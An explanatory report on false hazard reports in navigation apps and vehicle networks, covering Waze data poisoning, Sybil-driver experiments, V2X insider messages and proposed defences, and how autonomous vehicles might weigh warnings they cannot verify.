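# False hazard reports and autonomous vehicles: how traffic systems have been misled, and how a vehicle should weigh a warning it cannot check

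## How a hazard warning reaches an autonomous vehicle

An autonomous vehicle is a car or truck that a computer drives, with nobody at the wheel. The most familiar kind is the robotaxi, which carries passengers through city traffic. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs almost 4,000 robotaxis in the United States, and Amazon's Zoox ran about a hundred in mid-2026. Each vehicle has cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), and its software compares their data with a detailed onboard map.

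Those sensors have a limited range, and a bend, a parked truck or smoke can hide a crash until the vehicle has almost reached it. Warnings of more distant hazards have to come from someone else. A hazard report is any message or sign that warns road users of a danger or obstruction ahead, whoever sends it. Some hazard reports are false, through error or malice, and a vehicle often has to respond before it can check.

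The vehicle can then make two kinds of error. It can act on a hazard that isn't there, which is a false alarm, or fail to act on one that is, which is a missed hazard. A family with a smoke alarm can make both errors, leaving the house because of burnt toast and then, after several such alarms, sleeping through a real fire.

In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, who heads the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to autonomous vehicle companies about vehicles that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison refused to treat such scenes as rare "edge cases", according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). A vehicle that heeded more warnings would better meet Morrison's standard, but it would also be easier to fool.

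### Who can send a warning, and what a false one costs

**Apps and map services.** Drivers using Waze, a Google-owned navigation app, can report a crash, a pothole or a stopped car, and the app shows the report to others heading the same way. These crowd-sourced reports come from ordinary road users or their devices rather than an authority. Anyone with a phone can send a false one with a few taps.

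Authorities also report through these apps. Cities and road agencies submit closures to Waze, and since July 2026 those that keep their records in Esri's mapping software can send them directly to Google Maps and Waze, according to Mitchell's *Esri Opens Community Maps Road Closure Sharing to Google Maps And Waze*. Fire engines and tow trucks send alerts too. More than 5,000 American agencies have fitted their vehicles with Haas Alert's Safety Cloud, which sends digital alerts to nearby drivers, and tens of millions of people receive those alerts through Waze and Apple Maps, as Axios' *Digital emergency alerts could help reroute robotaxis* (2026) reported. One screen can therefore show a stranger's report, a city engineer's closure and a fire engine's position, which deserve quite different amounts of trust.

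Even official entries can become outdated. Waze reopens a closed road on its map when the submitted end time passes or the agency sends an update. It also does so when its algorithm detects significant driving on the road, so ordinary drivers can override the agency's closure.

Vehicles and roadside equipment can exchange data directly by radio, which is called V2X (vehicle-to-everything). *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) describes the main types of message. A status message, called a CAM in European standards and a BSM in North American ones, is sent repeatedly and gives the sender's position, speed and heading. A hazard message, called a DENM in Europe, is sent when something happens, such as a crash or emergency braking. Another European type lists objects that the sender's own sensors have detected, so a receiver can learn about a pedestrian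 it cannot see.

*A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management* (Shahariar and Phillips, 2025) gives the radio's range as up to about a kilometre. Other vehicles can relay a hazard message beyond that, and roadside units repeat it until somebody resolves the event. In the networks the paper covers, a central authority registers every vehicle and roadside unit and can blacklist the ones that misbehave. Sending a false message is therefore harder and riskier than in an app, because the sender needs a radio and valid credentials (in practice, digital certificates) and could lose them, although the owner of a properly equipped car already has both.

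Cones, barriers, flares, closure boards and a police officer's raised hand are physical hazard reports, which the vehicle has to read with its own sensors. They carry no proof of who put them there. Anyone with a cone can place it, but they have to do so in person, where passers-by may notice. A cone also affects only the vehicles that pass it, whereas a message can reach vehicles across a whole district.

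Autonomous vehicles can also have trouble reading genuine signs correctly. Waymo told regulators in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix that April. In November the company announced two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and over manual traffic control, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

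**Orders from officials.** Police, fire departments, weather services and city governments can warn the operating company instead of the car. During a power cut across much of San Francisco in December 2025, Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road immediately, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*. California has since given officials a more formal tool. They can order autonomous vehicles to leave or stay out of a zone called an avoidance area.

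To send a false order, somebody would have to impersonate an official, which is a crime in most places, or misuse a real official's access. This makes official orders the hardest and riskiest channel to abuse. But a single order can move an entire fleet, so orders still need checking even though false ones are rare.

### A genuine sender can send a false message

Most V2X security concerns authentication, which is proof of who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. The sender attaches a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the receiver verifies it before using the message. This stops an outsider from forging a message in someone else's name or altering one in transit, but it does not show that the content is true.

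Gaber and colleagues note that an authorised sender can still report false positions, speeds or events, or reuse outdated information. In one of their examples, a car reports a false speed or position, and the car behind may not slow in time and could run into it. Every signature in that exchange would be valid. A faulty speed sensor in an honest driver's car would also produce false reports with valid signatures.

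An insider is a sender with valid credentials who sends false information. Shahariar and Phillips say that in vehicle networks, cryptography can stop unauthorised attackers but cannot by itself stop insiders. They propose trust management as a second line of defence, in which vehicles or roadside units score senders and their messages and discount those with low scores. They acknowledge that this protection is also incomplete, because a sender with a good record may start lying at any time.

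Several reports that agree are stronger evidence of a hazard than one, but only if they come from separate senders. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent participants. On the road, one sender might broadcast under several false identities, some of them belonging to ghost objects, which are vehicles or obstacles that exist only in messages. Ten reports from that sender are no better evidence than one, so a vehicle that merely counts reports will be misled. Signatures on the messages show that the senders are separate only if the authority behind the signatures has kept any one party from collecting several identities.

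### Rerouting, slowing and braking

A vehicle that receives a warning can respond in roughly three ways: change route, slow down and look, or brake hard. These responses differ in how much time they require and how serious a mistake would be.

At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 29 metres a second. A report of a crash three kilometres ahead gives it more than a minute and a half, enough to pick another exit. A radio message from a kilometre away gives it about 34 seconds. Braking hard at 7 metres per second squared, the car stops in about 60 metres and four seconds.

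Changing route on a false report usually wastes a few minutes. The passenger may not pay for the detour, since Waymo bases its fares on the most direct route, whichever way the car goes. The vehicle can also reroute again if better information arrives. The damage grows when many vehicles act on the same report. Shahariar and Phillips point out that false messages can send vehicles on needless detours, sometimes into a queue around a real hazard elsewhere.

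Slowing down briefly delays the people behind, and on a fast road it adds some risk, because a car moving well below the speed of traffic is itself a hazard. But it gives the vehicle more time to examine the reported spot with its own sensors as it approaches. This helps only if the vehicle then makes the right decision. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Texas entered an impassable flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road at reduced speed. The recall documents describe the fault as a vehicle that "may slow but not stop" when it detects an impassable flooded lane, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026).

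Hard braking can immediately endanger other people. If two cars are travelling at the same speed with equally good brakes, the one behind avoids a collision only if its gap is longer than the distance it covers before its brakes engage. For a driver who takes a second and a half to react at 65 miles per hour, that distance is about 44 metres, and plenty of freeway drivers follow more closely. A vehicle that brakes hard in response to a false crash report can therefore cause a real crash, which correcting the report cannot undo. A vehicle ought to require much more evidence for an emergency stop than for rerouting, where a single doubtful report may be enough.

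Time pressure favors acting on a warning early, because the easiest responses are the first to become unavailable. On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox vehicle in heavy smoke entered a fire scene before anyone had marked it off with cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and reversed under the guidance of a remote employee. Firefighters then put cones across two of the three through-lanes. Zoox gave this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) and reported no injuries. If the vehicle had been warned a few streets earlier, it could have taken another route. Brock Aun, chief strategy officer at Haas Alert, argues for outside alerts in general because a vehicle that relies only on onboard detection finds a hazard when it is already upon it. Aun sells such alerts, but the argument is sound, since onboard sensors generally can't detect a hazard several streets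 away.

### What operators have said about using outside reports

Public statements on this are thin, and most of them come from Waymo, usually after something went wrong.

The clearest examples concern the weather. In May 2026 flash floods in Atlanta trapped several Waymo cars, and one passenger's ride got stuck in water three times. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that the flooding had begun before any flash flood advisory went out, and called National Weather Service alerts "just one of the inputs in our weather monitoring". It did not answer when the paper asked how a car would respond to a flood with another cause, such as a burst water main. Waymo also suspended service in Texas because of a forecast, saying that it monitors "forecasts, alerts, and live weather conditions", as quoted in WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue*. So Waymo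 uses outside warnings to decide whether to run a service, but it is unclear from its statements on the floods whether an alert changes how an individual car drives.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check first. On the Saturday of the San Francisco power cut, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the requests piled up until the delays added to the congestion. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo promised updates that would give its cars "specific power outage context" so that they could cross such junctions more decisively. Information about a whole region would then change how a car drives at a single junction. Waymo did not say whether the information would come from the electricity company, the city or its own other cars.

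If a Waymo car's sensors disagree with its stored map, the car can reroute and automatically send the change to the operations centre and the rest of the fleet, though the mapping team checks some changes first (Waymo, 2020). These are hazard reports too, but they come from cars that Waymo owns and maintains.

Waymo's help pages are vaguer about routing. In an older version, *Routing*, Waymo said it chose routes by "current road conditions", including construction and traffic, but did not name the source of the data. In a newer version, it mentions only the cars' own sensors and software as the basis for changing route. After the freeway incidents, Waymo told NHTSA that it had made operational changes to identify planned construction zones better, again without naming a source. Its pothole pilot with Waze sends data from Waymo's cars to Waze, but in *Partnering with Waze to help cities patch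 their potholes* the company did not say whether it receives any data in return. Waymo did not say in any of these statements whether its cars use V2X messages or crowd-sourced reports from other drivers.

Zoox has said less: it told NHTSA that it had strengthened its "existing operational measures" for keeping away from active fires, but did not explain how it learns where the fires are. A Zoox job advertisement, which survives as a repost on a recruitment site, mentions "live traffic data among other inputs" in the work of its route-planning team. The advertisement is weak evidence, and the source of the data is unclear.

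The Trucker reports that Kodiak's driverless trucks now send alerts through Safety Cloud when they stop on the shoulder, and that the company may later let them receive alerts from other vehicles and first responders and use those alerts in their decisions. Aun told Axios in July 2026 that Haas Alert was talking to all the major autonomous vehicle companies but had no pilot to announce. Aun said the companies prefer sensing built into the vehicle and are reluctant to rely on anything that reaches it through the cloud.

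## False reports by real Waze users

The fullest account of false Waze reports, published in June 2016, comes from Takoma Park, Maryland, a suburb of Washington. During a months-long road repair, Waze and other apps sent drivers past the home of Timothy Connor, a water engineer, although the marked detour ran several blocks away. Traffic rose by several hundred cars an hour. One afternoon Connor counted a car every two seconds, although parked cars left room for only one lane. He complained to the police and the public works department, and he and his neighbours put up "No Through Traffic" signs, but the cars kept coming. So every rush hour he falsely reported a wreck, a speed trap or some other blockage on his street on Waze.

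Connor's false reports "didn't do much," he said in the Daily Herald's *Traffic-weary homeowners and Waze are at war, again*. Within two weeks they had stopped appearing on the map. Traffic eased when the repair ended, but he said it stayed three or four times as heavy as before.

A help page for Waze's partners suggests why Connor had so little effect. Crashes and hazards appear as pins that warn drivers, but only road closures change anyone's route. If the same rule applied in 2016, his false crash reports could have put off a few drivers who saw the pin, while the app went on recommending his street.

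Connor had read about the tactic in stories from Los Angeles, where neighbours filed false blockages together so that the reports would support one another. This was not a Sybil attack, because the neighbours were real people using their own phones, but reports that people agree on beforehand are hardly better evidence than a single report. Connor admitted what he did and described the result, but the Los Angeles campaigns are less well documented. The Daily Herald named none of the participants, and the claim that the campaigns failed came from Waze. Portland, Oregon, had more success with real obstacles. The city put barrels on parts of a street that it had redesigned as a bicycle route, and a local publisher said the apps reacted quickly.

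### False police sightings

In February 2015 an NBC station in Miami reported that hundreds of police officers had downloaded Waze to feed it false data. At the time, police organisations were pressing Google to remove the feature that shows officers' locations, which they said put officers in danger. Other outlets repeated the claim about false data as fact, including PhoneArena in *Miami cops enter false data on Waze*.

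Much less of the story was confirmed. Naked Security's *Are Miami cops really flooding Waze with fake police sightings?* reports that the station's reporter named Javier Ortiz of the local police union as the source, and said the union had told officers to download the app. Naked Security asked Ortiz whether the union had also told them to file false reports, but he had not answered by the article's last update. Major Delrish Moss, a Miami police spokesman, denied that any such practice existed but allowed that individuals might have acted alone. Waze said police alerts in Miami were at their normal rate.

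Waze had an interest in saying so, but hundreds of officers inventing sightings every day should have raised the count. The figure can't rule out a handful of officers doing this, and it wouldn't reveal any who marked real police as gone. A video from early 2026 appears to show an officer in a police cruiser responding to a Waze alert for police ahead by reporting that nobody is there. Wilson points out in *Police Officer Opens Waze. Then He Changes The Warnings About Traffic Cops* that a single such response shortens an alert's life but doesn't delete it for everyone.

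Officers may also want drivers to see them. A commenter on the video who claimed to be a former officer said they had marked police on the map to slow drivers down, especially on busy shifts. *The 5 Biggest Issues With Waze's Police Sighting Feature* (deCourville, 2026) describes reports that circulated in March 2026 of a police department adding its own markers to a stretch of road. Such markers are false only if no officer is there, and it is unclear from either account whether one was.

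### How Waze says it corrects itself

Waze relies mainly on other drivers to catch false reports. If someone invents a crash, its spokeswoman Julie Mossler said in 2016, "the next 10 people are going to report that it's not there". Each report now has a reliability score, which starts in the middle of the scale and depends on other users' reactions and the reporter's standing. Waze removes a report after a few "Not there" answers if nobody supports it.

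Waze officials also said in 2016 that the system can tell when a user isn't moving, which should expose someone reporting a jam from home. It is unclear how widely Waze applies this check. The man who posted the police video wanted Waze to stop stationary vehicles from answering alerts, and Wilson traced the same request to a 2014 forum post.

Waze said in 2015 that it gave more weight to heavy users and terminated accounts that showed a pattern of false information. Waze's *Report police sightings* also describes a limit on excessive reporting, with blocks of 24 hours for a first flag, seven days for a second and 30 days for a third. These measures detect frequent reports more easily than false ones. In *False police reports in entrance to Millville* (2022), an Ohio driver complained on Waze's forum that one user posted two or three false police sightings on the same road every morning.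 The driver had been answering "Not there", and two years later wrote in the same thread that the user was still doing it. This is one unverified complaint, but a few reports a day may well not trigger a system designed to detect spam.

Waze treats closure reports more strictly because they reroute traffic. A report changes the reporter's own route immediately, but other users see the closure only after more users report it, as Waze's *Report road closures* explains. Waze cancels the closure if it detects traffic on the road, and can cancel an agency's closure for the same reason. According to a guide for volunteer editors on Waze's site, a user therefore cannot close a busy road.

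The delay that keeps out false closures also holds back true ones. In *Road Closed not showing on live map*, a resident of Southampton, England, asked why Waze did not show a nearby road as closed for roadworks. An editor replied that app users had reported the closure, but not enough of them for others to see it. The editor then entered it by hand.

### When nobody passes to contradict a report

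Waze users correct an error faster on busier roads. If one driver in twenty has Waze open and answers an alert, Mossler's ten answers would take 200 cars. On Connor's street at its busiest, 200 cars passed in under seven minutes. On a country road at night with six cars an hour, they would take more than 33 hours. Removal may need fewer than ten answers, which would shorten both times, but correction on the quiet road would still take 300 times as long.

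That delay does limited harm when a crash is invented, because the pin leaves the route unchanged. Drivers arrive, perhaps a little slower than usual, and find no crash. A false closure is worse, because drivers who obey it never see that the road is open. When security expert Bruce Schneier posted the residents' story in *Waze Data Poisoning* (2016), a reader objected to Mossler's claim on the grounds that if Waze routes everyone around the place, no driver is left to report that it's clear.

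Some drivers will still take the road, because they live there or ignore the app. According to Wazeopedia, a manual for Waze's volunteer map editors, this traffic should lift a mistaken closure within "a few minutes". But Waze suspends the closure only while it detects traffic. On a road with little traffic, the closure could return between cars, or there might never be enough cars to suspend it. Cars without Waze don't help, since they send it no data.

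In Alaska, where roads are sparse, both private users and Waze's own closures account had wrongly marked critical highways as fully closed, according to *Restricting Unauthorized Closures of Major Highways in Alaska*, a thread on Waze's forum. The poster, who didn't accuse anyone of lying, warned that detours could exceed eight hours and that other navigation apps copied the errors. Someone replied that Waze had no way to restrict closures in a state to approved editors or partners.

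Waze reports now reach drivers who don't use Waze. *How Do GPS Apps Like Google Maps Know When There's Police Ahead?* (Alvi, 2026) explains that Google Maps shows police sightings from Waze. Since March 2026, Estonia has displayed Waze reports of crashes, stopped vehicles and objects on the road on electronic signs up to 10 kilometres before the spot. Whether a report appears depends on how many users have confirmed the event (Estonian Transport Administration, 2026). On busy stretches, an operator also checks each warning during the traffic centre's working hours. Elsewhere the signs generally change automatically, so quiet roads lack this check, and users there are also slowest to dispute a false report.

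American road agencies have been warier. Franz's 2018 presentation, *Assessing Value of Waze Data for TIM Applications*, found that most state transport departments discarded users' reports of closures, police and cars stopped on the shoulder, along with any report that had a low reliability score.

### How accurate the reports are

Most people who report to Waze have no reason to lie, so the measurements mostly cover honest reports. In *Evaluating the Reliability, Coverage, and Added Value of Crowdsourced Traffic Incident Reports*, Amin-Naseri, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) compared a year of Waze reports with the incidents that Iowa's traffic managers logged that year. Waze covered 43.2% of the logged crashes and congestion. Its reports came on average 9.8 minutes earlier than those from a system that infers trouble from the movement of tracked vehicles. A car at 65 miles per hour covers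 more than ten miles in that time, so the earlier report could easily determine whether it can still take another road.

The 43.2% is the share of known incidents that Waze caught, so it indicates how often Waze misses hazards, not how often its reports are true. The share of true reports is harder to measure, because a Waze report with no match in the official log may be false or may describe a real crash that the managers never recorded.

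In a 2025 study from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, *Developing a Prediction Model for Real-Time Incident Detection*, Hossain, Lee and colleagues trained models to predict whether a Waze alert was genuine. One model reached an AUC of 0.90, meaning that it rated a randomly chosen true alert above a randomly chosen false one 90% of the time. The most useful predictors included the time of day, the type of road and the ratings attached to the report. A receiver can therefore judge a good deal about whether an alert is true before anyone reaches the spot. The result may not hold for people who lie on purpose, since they can choose when and where to report.

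Honest volunteers' reports are mostly accurate when they have to include a photo. In *CommuniSense*, Santani, Njuguna and colleagues (2015) gave 30 people in Nairobi an app for photographing potholes and speed bumps. The participants had nothing to gain from making up hazards. Over two weeks they sent 254 reports, and online workers who checked them agreed with 92%.

### Learning from people who have a reason to lie

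Economists call a message "cheap talk" when it is free to send, the receiver can't verify it, and the sender cares how the receiver responds. *To Save Mobile Crowdsourcing from Cheap-talk* (Hao and Duan, 2023) applies the idea to platforms such as Waze and TripAdvisor, and separates biased users from attackers who want to do as much damage as possible. A resident who wants a street to look blocked will report truthfully when it is blocked, so a platform that discards all reports from such residents loses real information.

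Their examples include residents' false reports and police officers who post that a road is free of congestion to attract speeders. They cite the Naked Security article on Miami for the police example, but the article doesn't mention officers doing this, so the example is weak evidence that anyone has done it.

In the model, the road (or hotel) is in one of two conditions, and every user knows which. Each user is biased and wants the platform's estimate to be either as high or as low as possible. The platform knows how common each bias is, but not which users have it. It receives all the users' messages at once and chooses the estimate that minimises its expected squared error.

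Suppose a street is clear on 70% of days, with no delay, and blocked on the other 30%, with an average delay of 20 minutes. Half the users are residents who want it to look blocked, and half are shopkeepers who want it to look clear to attract passing trade. A platform that ignores every report always predicts a six-minute delay, and not knowing the road's condition adds 84 to its mean squared error.

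In Hao and Duan's model, the platform always loses more by counting users' votes and following the majority than by ignoring the votes. Each user sends the message that suits them, so the result depends on whether more residents or shopkeepers took part, not on the state of the road. With five users the majority is wrong half the time, and the error rises as the number of users grows to 200.

The proposed remedy is for the platform to take users' motives into account. In one of the paper's four equilibria (situations in which nobody gains by changing behaviour), the residents always say "blocked" and the shopkeepers tell the truth. The platform can then treat the road as clear after a single "clear" message, however many people say "blocked". With five users the error falls to about 8, and each additional user cuts it roughly in half. In this model, the shopkeepers stay honest because the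 platform relies on their reports only if they are honest.

That last step is doubtful. Once the platform accepts every "clear" message, a shopkeeper can gain by sending one while the street is blocked. Shopkeepers benefit from honesty only if the platform would detect the change in behaviour and stop accepting such messages. Hao and Duan assume that users care about their average result over the long run, but they also assume that users are anonymous and can hide their past reviews, which makes a change hard to detect.

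Their other remedy is for a platform that can ask only one user. If the user reports once and the platform acts once, the only rule that keeps the user honest amounts to ignoring the report. Over many periods, the platform can do better by announcing beforehand how it will combine the user's first report with the conditions it later observes, and by adjusting its estimates so that neither kind of user can expect to gain by lying. As the number of periods grows, the error approaches zero.

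For this to work, the road must stay in the same condition, and the platform must find out after each period what conditions really were. A pothole could meet both requirements, but a crash that clears within an hour doesn't, and the platform may observe nothing on an empty road at night. The model is also too pessimistic because it leaves out disinterested drivers, who make up much of Waze's real traffic. It is too optimistic about collusion, which Hao and Duan leave to future work. The neighbours in Los Angeles were colluding, and so were the Miami officers, if the story about them was true. Software that imitates many drivers at once poses a similar problem.

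### Potholes found by robotaxis

In April 2026 Waymo and Waze announced a pilot in which Waymo's robotaxis report potholes to the app, detecting them with their sensors and by the jolt of driving over them. Waymo had already found about 500 in the first five areas (the San Francisco Bay Area and metropolitan Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta). Cities and state transport departments receive the data through a free Waze service, along with drivers' own pothole reports. Waze users in those areas see an alert as they approach a pothole, and they can confirm or reject it as they would any other report.

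Waymo justifies the pilot by saying that cities rely on residents' phone calls and manual inspections, which give an incomplete picture. The company plans to extend the scheme to more cities, according to CBS News' *Waymo launches pothole data-sharing program in Austin*. Robotaxis would report a pothole whether or not anyone nearby complains, and they have no reason to file false reports to keep a street quiet. Because they pass the same places repeatedly, including at night, they could also contradict a false report on a road with few Waze users, although Waymo has not announced any such use.

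Waymo's cars could still all make the same mistake, because they run the same software. If it mistakes a patch of tar for a hole, ten cars may report it, and their agreement adds little evidence. A human driver sees the road differently and can catch the error by tapping "Not there". The published data flow runs from car to app, so that answer corrects Waze's map but may never reach the cars.

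## Simulated drivers in Waze and Google Maps

Timothy Connor's false crash reports probably diverted few drivers because Waze picks routes mainly by speed. Phones running Waze or Google Maps send their positions as they move, and the service uses them to estimate traffic speed on each stretch of road and recommend the route predicted to be fastest. A driver who appears to crawl along a clear road can therefore divert more traffic than one who reports a false crash. Two university teams tested this on Waze's live map with simulated drivers.

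### A false jam on a campus in Haifa

In March 2014 students at the Technion, a technical university in Haifa, Israel, made Waze display a traffic jam that wasn't there. They wanted to show that one party could steer Waze's users by posing as many drivers, which is called a Sybil attack (Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues, *Exploiting Social Navigation*, 2015). They used 15 simulated drivers on a campus road. Waze marked the road in red with an average speed of 8 kilometres an hour, and kept showing the jam for about 20 minutes after the simulated drivers had stopped.

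The false jam also changed Waze's recommended route, from one of 1.5 kilometres that took three minutes to one of 1.6 kilometres that took four. The detour was trivial, but it directed drivers away from a clear road. When the team reported a jam by hand instead, Waze put a notice on the map but did not change the route.

The team stayed off major roads and chose the campus because it was small and fairly closed off, which limited the possible harm but did not rule it out. The campus also had plenty of real Waze users, which the team wanted so that the result would be credible. The team did not try false road closures because it judged the risk to real users too great.

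### Empty roads before dawn

A team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, wanted to find the limits of such deception and then design a defence. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reports the experiments, and *Ghost Riders* (2018) updates them.

The researchers took more care than the Technion team to keep real drivers out of the experiment. Their university's ethics board reviewed the plan. They chose rural roads with very few Waze users, usually worked between 3 and 5 a.m., and scanned the surrounding area for real users throughout. They stopped a test if one appeared (within 10 miles, according to SC Magazine), which happened only twice. They also picked areas with many alternative local roads, so that a false jam would not divert anyone on a long trip. They could not see users who had set the app to invisible,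 but they thought there would be few at that hour.

On an empty road, one simulated car moving slowly was enough to produce a jam on the map. Tests showed this on three roads in Texas and again on 18 roads in five other states and British Columbia. The jam lasted 25 to 30 minutes if nobody else drove by, but disappeared within two to five minutes once cars passed at normal speed. When slow and fast cars passed together, Waze's estimate was closer to the speed of the larger group, so enough simulated drivers could outweigh real ones. Waze rerouted a user whenever the false jam made the detour look faster. Quiet roads were the most vulnerable, as they were to false reports by single real users.

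Google Maps showed the false accidents, construction sites and objects on the road about two minutes after they appeared on Waze, without any check. It did not show the false jams. A driver who looked at both apps would have seen the same false report twice and might have thought that one app confirmed the other.

### How Waze answered

The Santa Barbara team tried to warn Google before first writing up the work in November 2014. Its contacts in Google's security and Android groups did not manage to reach Waze. The team then approached Niels Provos, who passed the findings on.

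Waze later changed the app to send a user's position only while the user was driving, and to hide where trips began and ended. The 2016 paper dates this update to April 2016, but the 2018 paper dates it to October 2015. Waze said in its documentation that the change was meant to save energy. The researchers estimated that it cut the location data available to an attacker by nearly a factor of ten. Simulated drivers could use that data to follow a real user, as the researchers had shown in tests on their own devices.

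The tracking drew most of the public attention. When the news site Fusion covered it in April 2016, Waze replied the next day that the coverage contained "a few severe misconceptions", Mobile World Live reported. Waze said the driver icons on its map were minutes old and that a user involved in the research had supplied her location and username. It also said it had added safeguards to stop simulated drivers from tracking people or affecting the system's behavior.

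Wang and colleagues then found that their tracking attack still worked on the updated app and reported this to Waze. In May 2016 a Waze product manager contacted them, and they began working together. Waze started to require verification by text message before showing identifiable information about nearby users. The team bypassed this check too and reported it. On the team's advice, Waze also removed the identifiers that had made users recognisable from one trip to the next.

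Most of these changes protect users' privacy. The two papers report no new test of false jams after the updates, so they don't show whether Waze became harder to fool about traffic.

### Phones that have met

The Santa Barbara team first considered simpler protections. Waze could check whether a phone's internet address belongs to a mobile network, limit how much each account sends, or verify new accounts by email or text. Each of these makes an attack harder, but a determined attacker can get around them. Waze could also discard reports that contradict one another, but the team warned that an attacker could then disable the service by sending contradictory reports.

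The paper's own proposal relies on physical meetings between devices, which software alone cannot fake on a large scale. It records these meetings as co-location edges, which are authenticated records that two devices were once physically close. To create one, Waze's server would choose two phones that appear to be near each other and tell one to broadcast a random code over Wi-Fi. The other would send back the code it heard. Phone Wi-Fi has a short range, so a correct answer is good evidence that the two phones were close.

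The team tried this with two cars on a highway at about 65 miles per hour. The second phone picked up the code 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart, and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres. Scanning took one or two seconds. The records could stay valid for months, so Waze would not need to run the check at every encounter.

Over time the records form a proximity graph, in which each point is a device and each edge joins two devices that have met. Real drivers often pass one another, so their devices become densely connected. An attacker who controls all the simulated devices can fake meetings between them, but simulated devices cannot pass a real car on the road. They can be linked to other drivers' devices only through real phones that the attacker carries past those drivers.

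The graph also needs a few points that Waze can trust from the start, and the team suggested Wi-Fi networks at known places, such as hotels. An algorithm called SybilRank then ranks every device by how easily trust can spread to it through the graph from those points.

Suppose a café's Wi-Fi network is the only trusted point. Ana's and Ben's phones have been near it. Ana's and Dev's phones have each been near both Ben's and Cara's. An attacker has one real phone, which once passed Dev's on the road, and runs three simulated phones, all linked to one another and to the real phone.

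SybilRank starts with all the trust at the café, say 216 points. At each step it moves all of each device's points along that device's edges, in equal shares. If some devices have met more than once, the edges between them carry a larger share. After one step, Ana's and Ben's phones have 108 points each. After two, the café has 72 and the four drivers' phones have 36 each. The first 12 points reach the attacker's real phone at the third step, and the simulated phones receive their first points at the fourth. SybilRank then divides each device's points by its number of edges, because a device with many contacts would otherwise score highly for that alone.

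| Device | Edges | Points after four steps | Points per edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café Wi-Fi (trusted) | 2 | 42 | 21.0 |
| Cara's phone | 2 | 32 | 16.0 |
| Ana's phone | 3 | 44 | 14.7 |
| Ben's phone | 3 | 44 | 14.7 |
| Dev's phone | 3 | 35 | 11.7 |
| Attacker's real phone | 4 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Each simulated phone | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |

Every real driver ranks well above the attacker's devices. All the attacker's trust has to cross the one edge from Dev's phone, and only 22 points cross it in four steps. Adding a thousand more simulated phones would only divide the same 22 points among more devices. The process has to stop early, because over enough steps trust would spread evenly, to about 8.3 points per edge for every device.

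### What the defence costs an attacker

The team tested the ranking on a computer-generated graph of 10,000 real users, with 1,000 simulated devices and ten trusted points. It scored the ranking by AUC, as Hossain and colleagues did for Waze alerts; a score of 1 means every simulated device ranks below every real one. When the attacker linked the simulated devices to real users through one real phone, the AUC stayed above 0.983, even if that phone had recorded 50,000 meetings with real users. The attacker needed at least 500 real phones to lower the AUC to 0.5, which is no better than chance.

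Larger fleets needed more meetings with real users. To keep the AUC below 0.75 with 3,000 simulated devices, the attacker needed 60,000 meetings spread over 500 phones, or 20 for each simulated device. Another ranking method, SybilSCAR, still scored above 0.8 against an attacker with 100 real phones, so the defence does not depend on one algorithm.

Small groups of simulated devices are harder to detect. With one real phone and 50,000 meetings, the AUC was 0.99 for a group of 100, 0.95 for 50 and 0.90 for 20. The Technion team needed 15 simulated drivers for its jam, and the Santa Barbara team needed one on an empty road. The defence therefore works best against large attacks on busy roads and is much less effective on quiet roads, where a false jam is easiest to create.

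Waze would also have to choose a cutoff for a good ranking. To illustrate the error rates, the team flagged the lowest-ranked 10% of devices. In a graph of 11,000 devices, that is 1,100, so even a perfect ranking would flag 100 real users along with the 1,000 simulated ones. Waze could choose a better cutoff, and Wang and colleagues propose a mild penalty. A flagged device would count for less in the traffic estimate and could make fewer queries about nearby users until it had met some real ones.

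Wang and colleagues had no real movement data on a large enough scale, and they decided against collecting it from Waze because of the privacy implications. They therefore built their graph from published models of how people encounter one another. They write in their 2016 paper that they don't expect their figures to match Waze's exactly, and that Waze could repeat the experiment on its own data.

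Adoption is another difficulty, because new users have no edges yet and some people will never let Waze use their Wi-Fi. The team suggested temporarily giving these users less weight, which would penalise some honest drivers for a privacy setting. The broadcast code changes constantly, so a stranger could not use it to identify a phone. But Waze would have a record of which users had been near each other, and users have some reason to object to that, since fears of tracking partly prompted the study.

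The defence also depends on real phones being expensive to gather and hard to carry around. The team called 500 phones a significant burden, which is probably true for a prankster but less so for a criminal group or a government.

### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

In February 2020 the German artist Simon Weckert showed that even real phones can create a false traffic jam in Google Maps. Android Central's *Artist creates fake traffic jams in Google Maps with 99 phones* describes how he collected 99 second-hand smartphones, started Google Maps navigation on all of them, and pulled them through the streets in a handcart. After about an hour Google Maps showed a long red stretch on a road with little traffic. *Digital Eyes on the Road* (Tavori, Turkcan and colleagues, 2026) reports Google's response that it refreshes its traffic display from aggregated anonymous data and did not then filter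 out such cases.

Weckert's phones were all real and reported their true positions, but Google mistakenly treated 99 phones as 99 vehicles. The Santa Barbara defence would not have caught this, because phones in a handcart can exchange Wi-Fi codes with passing drivers like any other phones. The defence tests whether a device physically exists, but estimating traffic also requires knowing how many separate vehicles the devices represent.

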